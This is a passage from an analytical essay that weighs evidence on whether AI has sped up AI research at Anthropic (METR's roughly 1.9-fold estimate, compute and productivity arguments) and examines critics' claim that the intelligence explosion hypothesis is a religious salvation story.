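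METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before then. This was the main issue by August, when Anthropic's risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

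The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

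In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In early November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy. Cotra thinks it has already met it. METR's estimate doesn't settle the question, because 1.9 is just below the threshold and the interval extends well above and below it. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy covers overall capabilities. And METR's baseline is the average pace over 19 months, which may be slower than the fastest earlier pace, one of the baselines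 in the policy.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra's calculation, described earlier, puts the required gain in labour at four to nine times, rising to about ten as the easier ideas run out. The lower end of her range allows for a smaller speed-up, or for one that AI only partly caused. The required gain rises because hiring and new chips used to make up for harder ideas at the old pace, but the number of people isn't growing any faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

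She compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside. This is worth more than ten times the staff, because people on a larger staff get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table repeats the calculation for each of METR's estimates, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The calculation assumes that efficiency normally supplies half of all progress, that labour and research compute matter equally, and that labour causes the whole speed-up.

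| Overall pace | Pace of efficiency gains | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

So the same assessment is compatible with AI that helps researchers modestly and with AI that has transformed their work.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of research compute. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were only 0.5, no amount of help from AI could make efficiency improve three times as fast. If the pace has doubled, either labour substitutes for compute fairly well or Anthropic has been adding research compute too.

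### The part played by research compute

The second possibility is the basis of the most detailed reply to METR's figure of 80 percent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which produces the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks instead at the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. He borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

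labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They have K times as many ideas to test, and each idea needs compute, so Tadepalli argues that the company would have a strong incentive to increase its research compute K-fold as well. If it does, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 percent of the gain and compute 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent covers both, AI's direct effect on researchers accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration, extra research compute for 36 percent, and other causes for the remaining 20 percent.

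Growth in research compute also changes the estimate of how much AI is helping. In this model, AI would have to make researchers 7.4 times as productive for efficiency to improve three times as fast with no extra research compute. If research compute also triples, they would need to be only three times as productive.

The argument is weak because Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives instead of observing it. The even split also holds only if each extra unit of compute costs the same however much the company uses, although the company would have to buy scarce chips or take them from customers. If the cost of one more unit doubled with each doubling of research compute, the company would add less compute, and AI's direct share of the total acceleration would be 62 percent instead of 44.

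Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. Anthropic would have had less reason to add research compute if AI hadn't multiplied the ideas worth testing. Someone who wants to know how fast the company would have moved without AI can reasonably also credit AI with the effect of the added compute. But a software intelligence explosion has to run on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so a test of that claim has to subtract the effect of the added compute. Tadepalli's version leaves a smaller feedback loop in software and makes the rest depend on the supply of chips. A company can shift chips from other uses to research, but not indefinitely. Raising research's share of total compute from 30 to 90 percent triples research compute and leaves only 10 percent to shift.

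Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules that restrict research compute. Anthropic has the figures needed to test that result, but outsiders do not. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how it allocates compute, how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Comparing research compute before and after October 2025 would show whether it rose as much as Tadepalli supposes.

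### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Cotra finds her tenfold estimate surprisingly close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Those reports only weakly support her estimate, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers, deciding at random whether they could use AI on each task. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took about 20 percent longer with AI. Yet when METR asked them afterwards, the programmers, who had used the tools for months, thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

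The finding of a slowdown is out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and its February 2026 update suggests that AI had begun to speed programmers up. But the trial was becoming less reliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers were also holding back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most (METR 2026). The trial therefore probably underestimated the benefit, while self-reports can overestimate it.

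Even when people time their own work accurately, they can overstate how much AI helps. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) distinguished a gain in speed from a gain in value. If a researcher makes ten charts in an hour with AI, and each would have taken an hour by hand, the gain in speed is tenfold. But if the researcher would have made only two of those charts without AI, because the other eight weren't worth the trouble, the gain in value is much closer to twofold.

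Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still thought the figure informative. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and found that they all implied coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. His result depends heavily on his assumption about the code, since an AI that writes three lines where a person would write one triples the count without producing anything more.

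A claim about productivity also needs a definition. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt examines the fourfold figure Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in the spring of 2026. He takes it to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings as well as typing. He thought a speed-up that large was very unlikely. Outside forecasts, however, have been too low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

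The latest experiment avoids several of these problems by giving everyone AI and the same task. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

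Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose easier or less valuable work, so the comparison is much cleaner than a survey. It also supplies some direct evidence of how much a better model helps research, which Cunningham and colleagues lacked when they calculated the growth condition. But it is one pilot on one task, which a computer can score by timing the script. It did not involve choosing what to work on, which may be the last part of research that people hand over. The 1.8 figure also covers only human working hours, so it would overstate the gain in a laboratory where people spend much of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

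### A one-time speed-up or compounding growth

METR's assessment is evidence, though much of it is hidden, that AI is making AI progress faster at one leading company, so the claim that the intelligence explosion hypothesis has no empirical support is now too strong. Critics could still make that claim in December 2025, when the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers had found a slowdown and estimates of the returns ratio were too uncertain to favour either side. An explosion in the stronger sense also requires each gain to bring the next one sooner, and an average over a single year can't show that.

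Three examples show why. Each is a way Anthropic could have made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old pace.

| What happened during the year | First six months | Last six months | Next year, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exceptional model added 0.9 years of progress at a stroke, and the pace was otherwise unchanged | Depends on the date of the model | Depends on the date of the model | 1.0 |
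| The pace rose at once to 1.9 times the old one and stayed there | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 |
| The pace climbed evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old one | 1.45 times | 2.35 times | 3.7 |

Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate. A step like that might reflect an unusually large model and never recur. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain, because they continue the steeper trend. Including them also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

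Reasoning models are another possible one-time cause. Epoch AI tested whether straight lines or accelerating curves better predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found acceleration on three of its four measures and attributed it to these models. But the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes much of their effect. They may have made the earlier trend steeper, which would make a further doubling after October 2025 more striking.

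It is much harder to tell whether the pace is faster but steady or still climbing. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 fits a climbing pace, but it is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's view that AI became the main cause only after late 2025 also suggests that AI's contribution has been growing, but the total pace could have stayed level if the other causes weakened as AI's contribution grew. Splitting the year in two could test this, but each half would contain fewer models and give a less certain estimate than the whole year.

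METR saw no bottleneck, including in compute or data, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. The pace could therefore climb, but this finding doesn't show that it has begun to. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

Even if AI progress were speeding up, that wouldn't prove it had passed the growth threshold. Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout the period, and if Tadepalli is right, it was adding research compute faster than before. Some of the gains therefore came from outside the software loop. To show that the loop sustains its own acceleration, researchers would have to subtract the effect of these inputs and find that the remaining gains still came faster each time.

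The evidence so far fits a one-time speed-up, probably caused mainly by AI, at least as well as it fits compounding growth. Another year of data would help distinguish the two. If Anthropic makes about 1.9 years of progress by October 2027, measured at the old pace, the speed-up will look like a lasting change to a faster rate. If it makes closer to four years of progress, without a matching surge in chips or staff, that will be the first strong evidence of compounding.

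## The charge that the hypothesis is a salvation story

People believed in an intelligence explosion for some sixty years before anyone had measurements like Anthropic's, and critics have long asked why. Many conclude that the hypothesis is a salvation narrative, a story in which a coming decisive event ends the present order and redeems or destroys humanity. They think the belief spread because it restates an old religious hope in technical language, not because the arguments for it are good.

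Most of these critics write about "the Singularity", meaning the predicted upheaval and not a mathematical infinity. They also tend to discuss the intelligence explosion together with the prediction that people will live forever by copying their minds into computers, which believers call uploading. Machines could improve machines at an accelerating rate without anyone uploading a mind, so a criticism of uploading may not apply to the intelligence explosion.

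### The parallel with apocalyptic religion

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci coined the name "Apocalyptic AI" for the predictions in popular books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. As Geraci (2010) explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he takes the term from ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He finds four features in both:

1. The world is divided. The ancient writers set good against evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil set the mind against the body.
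2. The division makes people miserable. In the ancient texts, the righteous suffer under evil powers. In the modern ones, people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades.
3. A new world will end the division. God will establish a kingdom, or intelligent machines will open up a virtual world and eventually turn the cosmos into a vast thinking computer.
4. People will need purified bodies to live there. The ancient writers promised angelic bodies, and Moravec and Kurzweil promise uploaded minds.

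In both cases, either God or evolution guarantees the outcome. Moravec and Kurzweil even expect a resurrection, in which future computers simulate the dead so accurately that they live again.

Geraci contrasts this with Japan. In the Shinto tradition, objects as well as living things can have sacred power, and Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. Robots could fit into the world as it already was, so nobody needed a future event to make them sacred.

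A closer comparison is with the Rapture, the belief of many American evangelicals that Christ will suddenly take believers up from the earth. In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, who predicted in his 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* that the Rapture would be followed by seven years of tribulation, the return of Christ, a thousand years of peace, and finally a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides cosmic history into six epochs. The Singularity comes at the end of the fifth, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads until it saturates the universe. According to Cole-Turner, both men believe that the great change will come within a generation and unfold in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

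The parallel also extends to personal salvation. Technology writer Kevin Kelly describes the Singularity on his blog The Technium as a kind of portal. In Kurzweil's version, anyone who lives long enough to reach it becomes immortal.

Other critics see the Singularity as one case of an older and wider religious tendency in science and technology. The historian David Noble, whom The Frailest Thing quotes in *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* (2015), called technology "an essentially religious endeavor" and held that it always had been. The philosopher Mary Midgley argued in *Science as Salvation* (1992) that scientists writing for the public often move from their findings to promises about the destiny of intelligence in the universe. She thought people needed large visions of this kind, but objected that these ones went uncriticized because they passed as science.

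### Two essays that call it faith

Two essays in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) accuse believers of relying on faith, but they discuss different beliefs. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes about software immortality. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, so whoever has the pattern is the person. Yet he concedes that if someone copied his pattern while he was alive, the copy would not be him. Proudfoot points out that he keeps the theory even though this contradicts it. She considers it a mark of faith to believe something despite seeing that it is false. According to terror management theory, in psychology, people believe in an afterlife partly to control their fear of death, and Proudfoot suggests that the Singularity offers the same comfort to people who don't believe in God.

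Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello attack belief in the Singularity itself. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) summarised the argument in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*. They say that belief in something momentous that nobody has seen can rest on a deductive argument, on direct observation, or on neither. The third option is fideism, the view that one ought to believe without evidence or even against it. They argue that the deductive arguments for the Singularity fail. They also argue that observation counts against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language. They conclude that only fideism is left, which they say may be acceptable in religion but not in science.

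More recent critics have turned to the AI companies. The philosopher Émile Torres calls the promise of a coming age of intelligence a "secular religion", made by atheists whose lives lacked the meaning traditional religion provides. Suzanne van Geuns, a religious studies scholar, discusses this charge in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) and notes that Torres grew up with Evangelical expectations of the end times. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, finds a related theme in some novels about the Singularity, in which humanity purifies itself of bodies, prejudices and superstitions, and religion survives only as a vestige.

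### The date that divides history

A salvation story needs a moment that separates the old world from the new, and in the intelligence explosion hypothesis the threshold is that moment. Wesley J. Smith's *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (First Things, 2011) appeared in May 2011, on the eve of a predicted date for the Second Coming. The first parallel it lists is that both events are supposed to happen at a specific moment. Kurzweil puts the Singularity at about 2045 and calls it "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The historian Thomas Moynihan observes in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* that even the fiercest opponents in the AI debate, those who want to speed up and those who want to slow down, believe in a historic threshold beyond which everything recognisably human may disappear.

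Van Geuns argues that talk of such a moment turns everything people wrote and discovered into preparation for the age that replaces them. Sam Altman, for example, has thanked our parents and grandparents for building the "scaffolding" of progress. Van Geuns finds the same pattern in the eugenicist Francis Galton, who announced in 1904 that eugenics should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He, too, presented an earlier source of authority as having carried humanity as far as it could.

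Of the four kinds of threshold, a capability threshold, such as the first machine to surpass every human, fits this role best. A growth threshold fits less well, because nothing visible happens when the growth exponent passes 1, and the doublings then shorten little by little. Moravec is one of Geraci's main examples of an apocalyptic writer, yet in Moravec's equations computers reach a singularity without crossing any special level on the way.

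An exponential curve can't supply a dividing date either, because it never becomes vertical and has no special point at which it bends. The Guardian's *God in the Machine*, an essay about transhumanism (the movement to overcome human limits through technology), describes Kurzweil's 2045 as the moment when progress curves into a vertical line. But the sharp bend always seems to be near the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends. If something doubles every two years, its graph reaches half its final height two years before the end, whether it ends in 2025 or 2045. To get a date from the curve, a forecaster has to name a level that matters and defend the choice.

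### Kurzweil and Good, feature by feature

The parallel is much closer for some authors than for others. The table compares Kurzweil, the critics' favourite example, with I. J. Good. The first four features come from Geraci, and the last two also come up repeatedly in the criticism.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Good |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Mind against body | Absent |
| Misery caused by the division | Slow thought, forgetting and death | Absent, though he thought human survival was at stake |
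| A perfect new world | Intelligence fills the universe | Human intelligence is left far behind, with no paradise promised |
| New bodies | Uploaded minds with virtual or robot bodies | Absent |
| A guaranteed outcome | A law of accelerating returns in evolution and technology | Only once people have built the first machine |
| A date close at hand | 2045 | 1978 in one paper, by 2000 in another |

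Kurzweil fits almost every row. He also openly uses the religious language that critics point to, calling the work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion.

But the comparison fails in places. In Lindsey's account God brings about the end and people can only choose sides, whereas in Kurzweil's people build the technology that starts the process. Cole-Turner adds that this difference isn't absolute, because superhuman intelligence then takes over. Lindsey's God exists from the beginning, while Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears only at the end, as a product of history. The Singularity is also not a final state, since Kurzweil expects further stages and perhaps further universes. His account includes no judgment of the dead. Geraci and Robinson recall that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld found the promises of such futurists at odds with most of what Christianity means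 by transcendence.

The parallel fits Good far less well. His 1965 paper opens with a claim about salvation, that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but his argument for an explosion doesn't depend on that claim. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Cole-Turner quotes the line without the condition. The parallel holds only in that Good predicted a decisive machine and gave a date that turned out to be wrong.

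The features most specific to apocalyptic religion (the divided world, the misery, the new bodies) therefore belong to the belief in uploading, and the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion doesn't require them. Geraci's and Proudfoot's criticism is a strong account of Kurzweil and Moravec, but it doesn't apply to someone who accepts Good's argument and expects to die at the usual age.

### Whether the resemblance makes the claim false

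Critics draw three different arguments from the parallel and don't always say which one they are making. The boldest is that the resemblance discredits the prediction. Thelot (2026) argues this openly in *The AI Apocalypse*, describing a pattern with six stages: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a point at which humanity's survival is in doubt, a rescue, and a utopia. Thelot says that warnings about AI follow this pattern, with AI researchers as the rescuers, and concludes that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and mainly reveal old, repressed fears.

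Thelot's own example shows why this doesn't follow. To explain how the fifth stage could work in a secular story, Thelot mentions scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. That story fits the pattern, but asteroids are real, and astronomers predict whether one will hit the earth by measuring its orbit. Similarly, Lindsey's book interprets the biblical prophecies of fire and brimstone as predictions of nuclear war, but that doesn't make nuclear weapons any less dangerous.

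Some of the critics accept that the charge does not refute the hypothesis. Proudfoot notes that explaining the Singularity as a remedy for the fear of death does not show that it is false, any more than it shows that religion is false. Geraci says his analysis matters whether or not the predictions come true. Believers have made the same point about the idea's history. When the novelist Charlie Stross traced transhumanism to the Russian religious thinker Nikolai Fedorov, a commenter in the online discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* replied that these roots are relevant only if today's transhumanists share Fedorov's mistaken beliefs, and another called the argument guilt by association.

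A statistical version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, all of them either wrong or still to come. If 200 have failed, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about 0.5 percent. But the rule applies only if the next prediction is of the same kind as the others, and most of those on the list came from reading scripture. A forecast based on research inputs and software efficiency is more fairly compared with other forecasts made that way, and their record is mixed.

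The resemblance could still be some evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose false forecasts are three times as likely as true ones to take the form of a salvation story. Someone who gave an explosion a 20 percent chance before noticing the resemblance should then lower it to about 8 percent. If they next saw a measurement five times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that wasn't, they should raise it to about 29 percent. Nobody has shown that the first ratio is three, and it may be close to one, because people tell dramatic stories about real upheavals as well as imaginary ones. Whatever the ratio, a modest doubt based on a story's form shouldn't outweigh good measurements.

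The charge of fideism has a different weakness because believers in the Singularity have arguments, as Bringsjord and Bringsjord show by trying to refute them. A commenter in the same discussion objected that someone who believes because of a bad argument is mistaken, not a fideist. The three grounds also leave too little room for ordinary forecasting. Nobody can prove next century's sea level by deduction or observe it today, but a forecast based on measured trends and physical models isn't an act of faith.

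Their main observation is also out of date. In 2011 they counted machines' failure to handle language as evidence against the Singularity. Machines now converse fluently, write software and prove theorems, so by the same reasoning the evidence supports the prediction somewhat more than it did. This doesn't establish that progress will accelerate, but believers in 2026 can cite observations that weren't available in 2011, including METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic.

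### Whether it explains the belief

Critics make a more careful argument when they leave open whether the prediction is true and claim only that people believe it for religious or psychological reasons, not because of the evidence. This is a claim about what causes the belief, so it needs its own evidence.

If fear of death drives belief in an intelligence explosion, then among people who know the same amount about AI, those who fear death most should be the most convinced. Researchers in terror management often remind some participants of their own death and compare them with others. The same method could test whether the reminder makes an intelligence explosion seem more likely. Proudfoot reports no such experiment and offers terror management theory only as one way to see the belief.

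The explanation would also have to cover people who expect the worst. Many of those who take an explosion most seriously think it could kill everyone, which isn't a comforting belief. Moynihan argues that extinction is a modern idea and differs from apocalypse, because an apocalypse brings justice, while extinction leaves a universe with no one in it who cares about justice. Fear of death may help explain why people hope to be uploaded, but it doesn't explain well why anyone would expect human extinction.

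Another difficulty for the charge is timing. Western culture was at least as Christian in 1965 as it is now, yet leading researchers took up Good's idea only recently, so a religious inheritance can't by itself explain why interest has grown. Progress in AI could, and so could the money invested in it.

Geraci's contrast with Japan is closer to the evidence this argument needs, because it compares cultures with different religious histories. It suggests that religion affects how people imagine robots and whether they welcome them. But two cultures are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show that religion determines whether people expect machines to improve machines.

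Even if most believers turned out to have religious motives, that wouldn't settle whether they were right. Someone may distrust a bridge because of a nightmare, and the bridge may still be unsafe. Motives matter most when we can't check a claim ourselves and have to take someone's word for it.

### The commercial motive

AI companies often ask us to take their word for things, and they have a financial motive, which is more ordinary than fear of death. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio raised this motive in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* on 17 November 2026, two days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. Salvaggio (2026) counts an intelligence explosion among the things that the AI boom has promised. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace, and notes that the company had redacted the most useful evidence and was seeking a valuation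 of $1.4 trillion.

The motive is real, since investors will pay more for a company that may soon be able to automate its own research, and they can't check the central claim because of the redactions. But Salvaggio doesn't show that the motive influenced the estimate. He describes METR's report as commissioned by Anthropic, though METR took no payment for it beyond free use of the company's models.

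Anthropic also had a reason to report a low figure, since reaching twice the normal pace would trigger duties under its own policy. A cynic could say that it gave a low figure in its August risk report to avoid those duties, and that it wrote in its November prospectus, to help sell shares, that it might soon reach the threshold. Since Anthropic had a motive to report either a low or a high figure, motive alone doesn't predict which it would report.

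To show that money was shaping the claims, a critic would have to find a pattern. For example, companies might raise their estimates of AI's contribution shortly before they seek investment, without a matching rise in outside measurements. Until someone finds such a pattern, the commercial motive is a good reason to demand the data, but it isn't evidence of what the data contain.

### Which questions the story leaves out

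The third argument is that a salvation narrative directs attention to some questions and away from others. This is the strongest argument because it holds even if an explosion is coming. Geraci makes this case about money and public policy, arguing that if the public accepts the religious promises in popular books, it also accepts particular reasons for funding robotics and a particular idea of what robots are for.

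Moynihan explains how an old religious pattern could distort an idea without making it false. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian expectation in disguise and therefore had no legitimate basis of its own. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in worldly progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. But in his account, Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to where history was going, and they stretched a sensible idea about accumulating knowledge until it seemed to provide one. Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening with AI. He says that religious echoes don't make its dangers any less real, but he distrusts the expectation that a safe superintelligence would bring history to a perfect end, because people who expect that may be tempted to rush towards it and to fix today's values in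 place forever.

The neglected questions include ownership and distribution. Van Geuns notes that companies train their models on humanity's shared writing and images, then sell access by subscription. People who see the change as simply the next stage of history don't have to ask who agreed to let companies do this. Thelot asks who gets to be saved and expects only people who can afford the technology to benefit. This concern about who benefits is a better argument than Thelot's inference about policy, and it is a reason to make policy.

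Salvaggio also questions the word "self" in "recursive self-improvement." The phrase suggests a single machine that remakes itself, and he asks where the boundary of that self lies. He argues that a closed loop with no new input behaves like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker, repeating the same sound until it becomes noise. Much of the recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers software can check, which doesn't necessarily make a model better at choosing what to work on.

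Salvaggio supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents could build the software for experiments, but they didn't respond to feedback or start again when an approach was clearly failing. This is evidence that people still supplied an essential part of the improvement loop, as METR also found at Anthropic. It weakens the idea of a machine improving itself alone, but not the growth condition, because a loop of people and machines can accelerate too.

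The story's emphasis on a single threshold has the same effect. It encourages people to ask when AI will cross that threshold, although a large, steady speed-up would be dangerous too. We can learn more about the next few years by asking duller questions, such as how long each round of improvement takes and how much research compute a company is adding.

Like the second argument, this one needs examples. To show that the frame distorts the discussion, a critic has to name a question that people would otherwise have asked. The evidence is mixed. Many people who worry about an explosion now study these duller questions. Calling something a secular religion can also distort the discussion, by shifting it from what AI will do to what is wrong with the people who are worried. Van Geuns makes this complaint about Torres, and argues that the term shouldn't be "a gotcha" and is more useful as a sign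 of where people have placed their hopes for the future.

Believers have objected to the label for years. Steven Kaas titled one reply *Rapture of the Nerds, Not*, rejecting a popular nickname for the Singularity. According to The Guardian, many transhumanists say they are continuing the Enlightenment and rely on reason and evidence. That is a fair description of what they intend, but they may not always succeed. We can check by looking at how they treat a forecast that is in danger of being wrong.

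### Signs that a forecast has become doctrine

One sign of a salvation story is a predicted date that keeps moving. Lindsey expected the end within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948, and 1988 passed without it. Cole-Turner writes that believers usually change the specific prediction and keep the broader faith, as the first Christians did when the dead had not risen within a few decades. Shermer's *In the Year 9595* (2012) predicts that the Singularity's date will keep moving too, saying that it is ten years away "and always will be".

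A predicted date that keeps moving doesn't prove that the prediction is doctrine, though. Someone who thinks the chance of an explosion is 10 percent every year can honestly say every year that they expect to wait ten years on average. But if the 10 percent were right, there would be only about a 4 percent chance of 30 years passing without an explosion. After 30 uneventful years, a forecaster who is following the evidence should doubt the 10 percent, while one who isn't will keep saying ten years without giving a reason.

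Some of the best-known forecasts are easier to check than others. Both of Good's dates failed. Since the 2000s, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by about 2045, so critics can check his forecasts despite his religious language. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that within thirty years we would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" (quoted in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*). That period ended in 2023, but nobody can be certain that the prediction failed, because we could have the means to create such an intelligence without having created it yet.

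Another sign is that no result would count against the belief. Minsky's "genuine capacity for self-improvement" protects the belief in this way, as does the view that the explosion began with the first brains. Anyone who expects compounding growth at Anthropic can avoid the problem by saying now what they would conclude if the company made only about 1.9 years of progress in the year to October 2027. Sceptics who once cited machines' clumsy conversation as evidence against the Singularity should likewise be able to name an ability that would change their minds, and to accept the result when a machine acquires it.

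The last sign is an undefined threshold. Salvaggio reports that in November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that the world was "a couple of months away" from AI as good as the best humans at AI research, and that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. To his credit, the dates are close and clear. But "as good as the best humans" could mean higher scores on checkable tasks, which might come very soon, or better judgement about which ideas to pursue, which might take longer. Before the first date arrives, he would need to say which tasks count, which researchers the AI has to match and who will judge the result.
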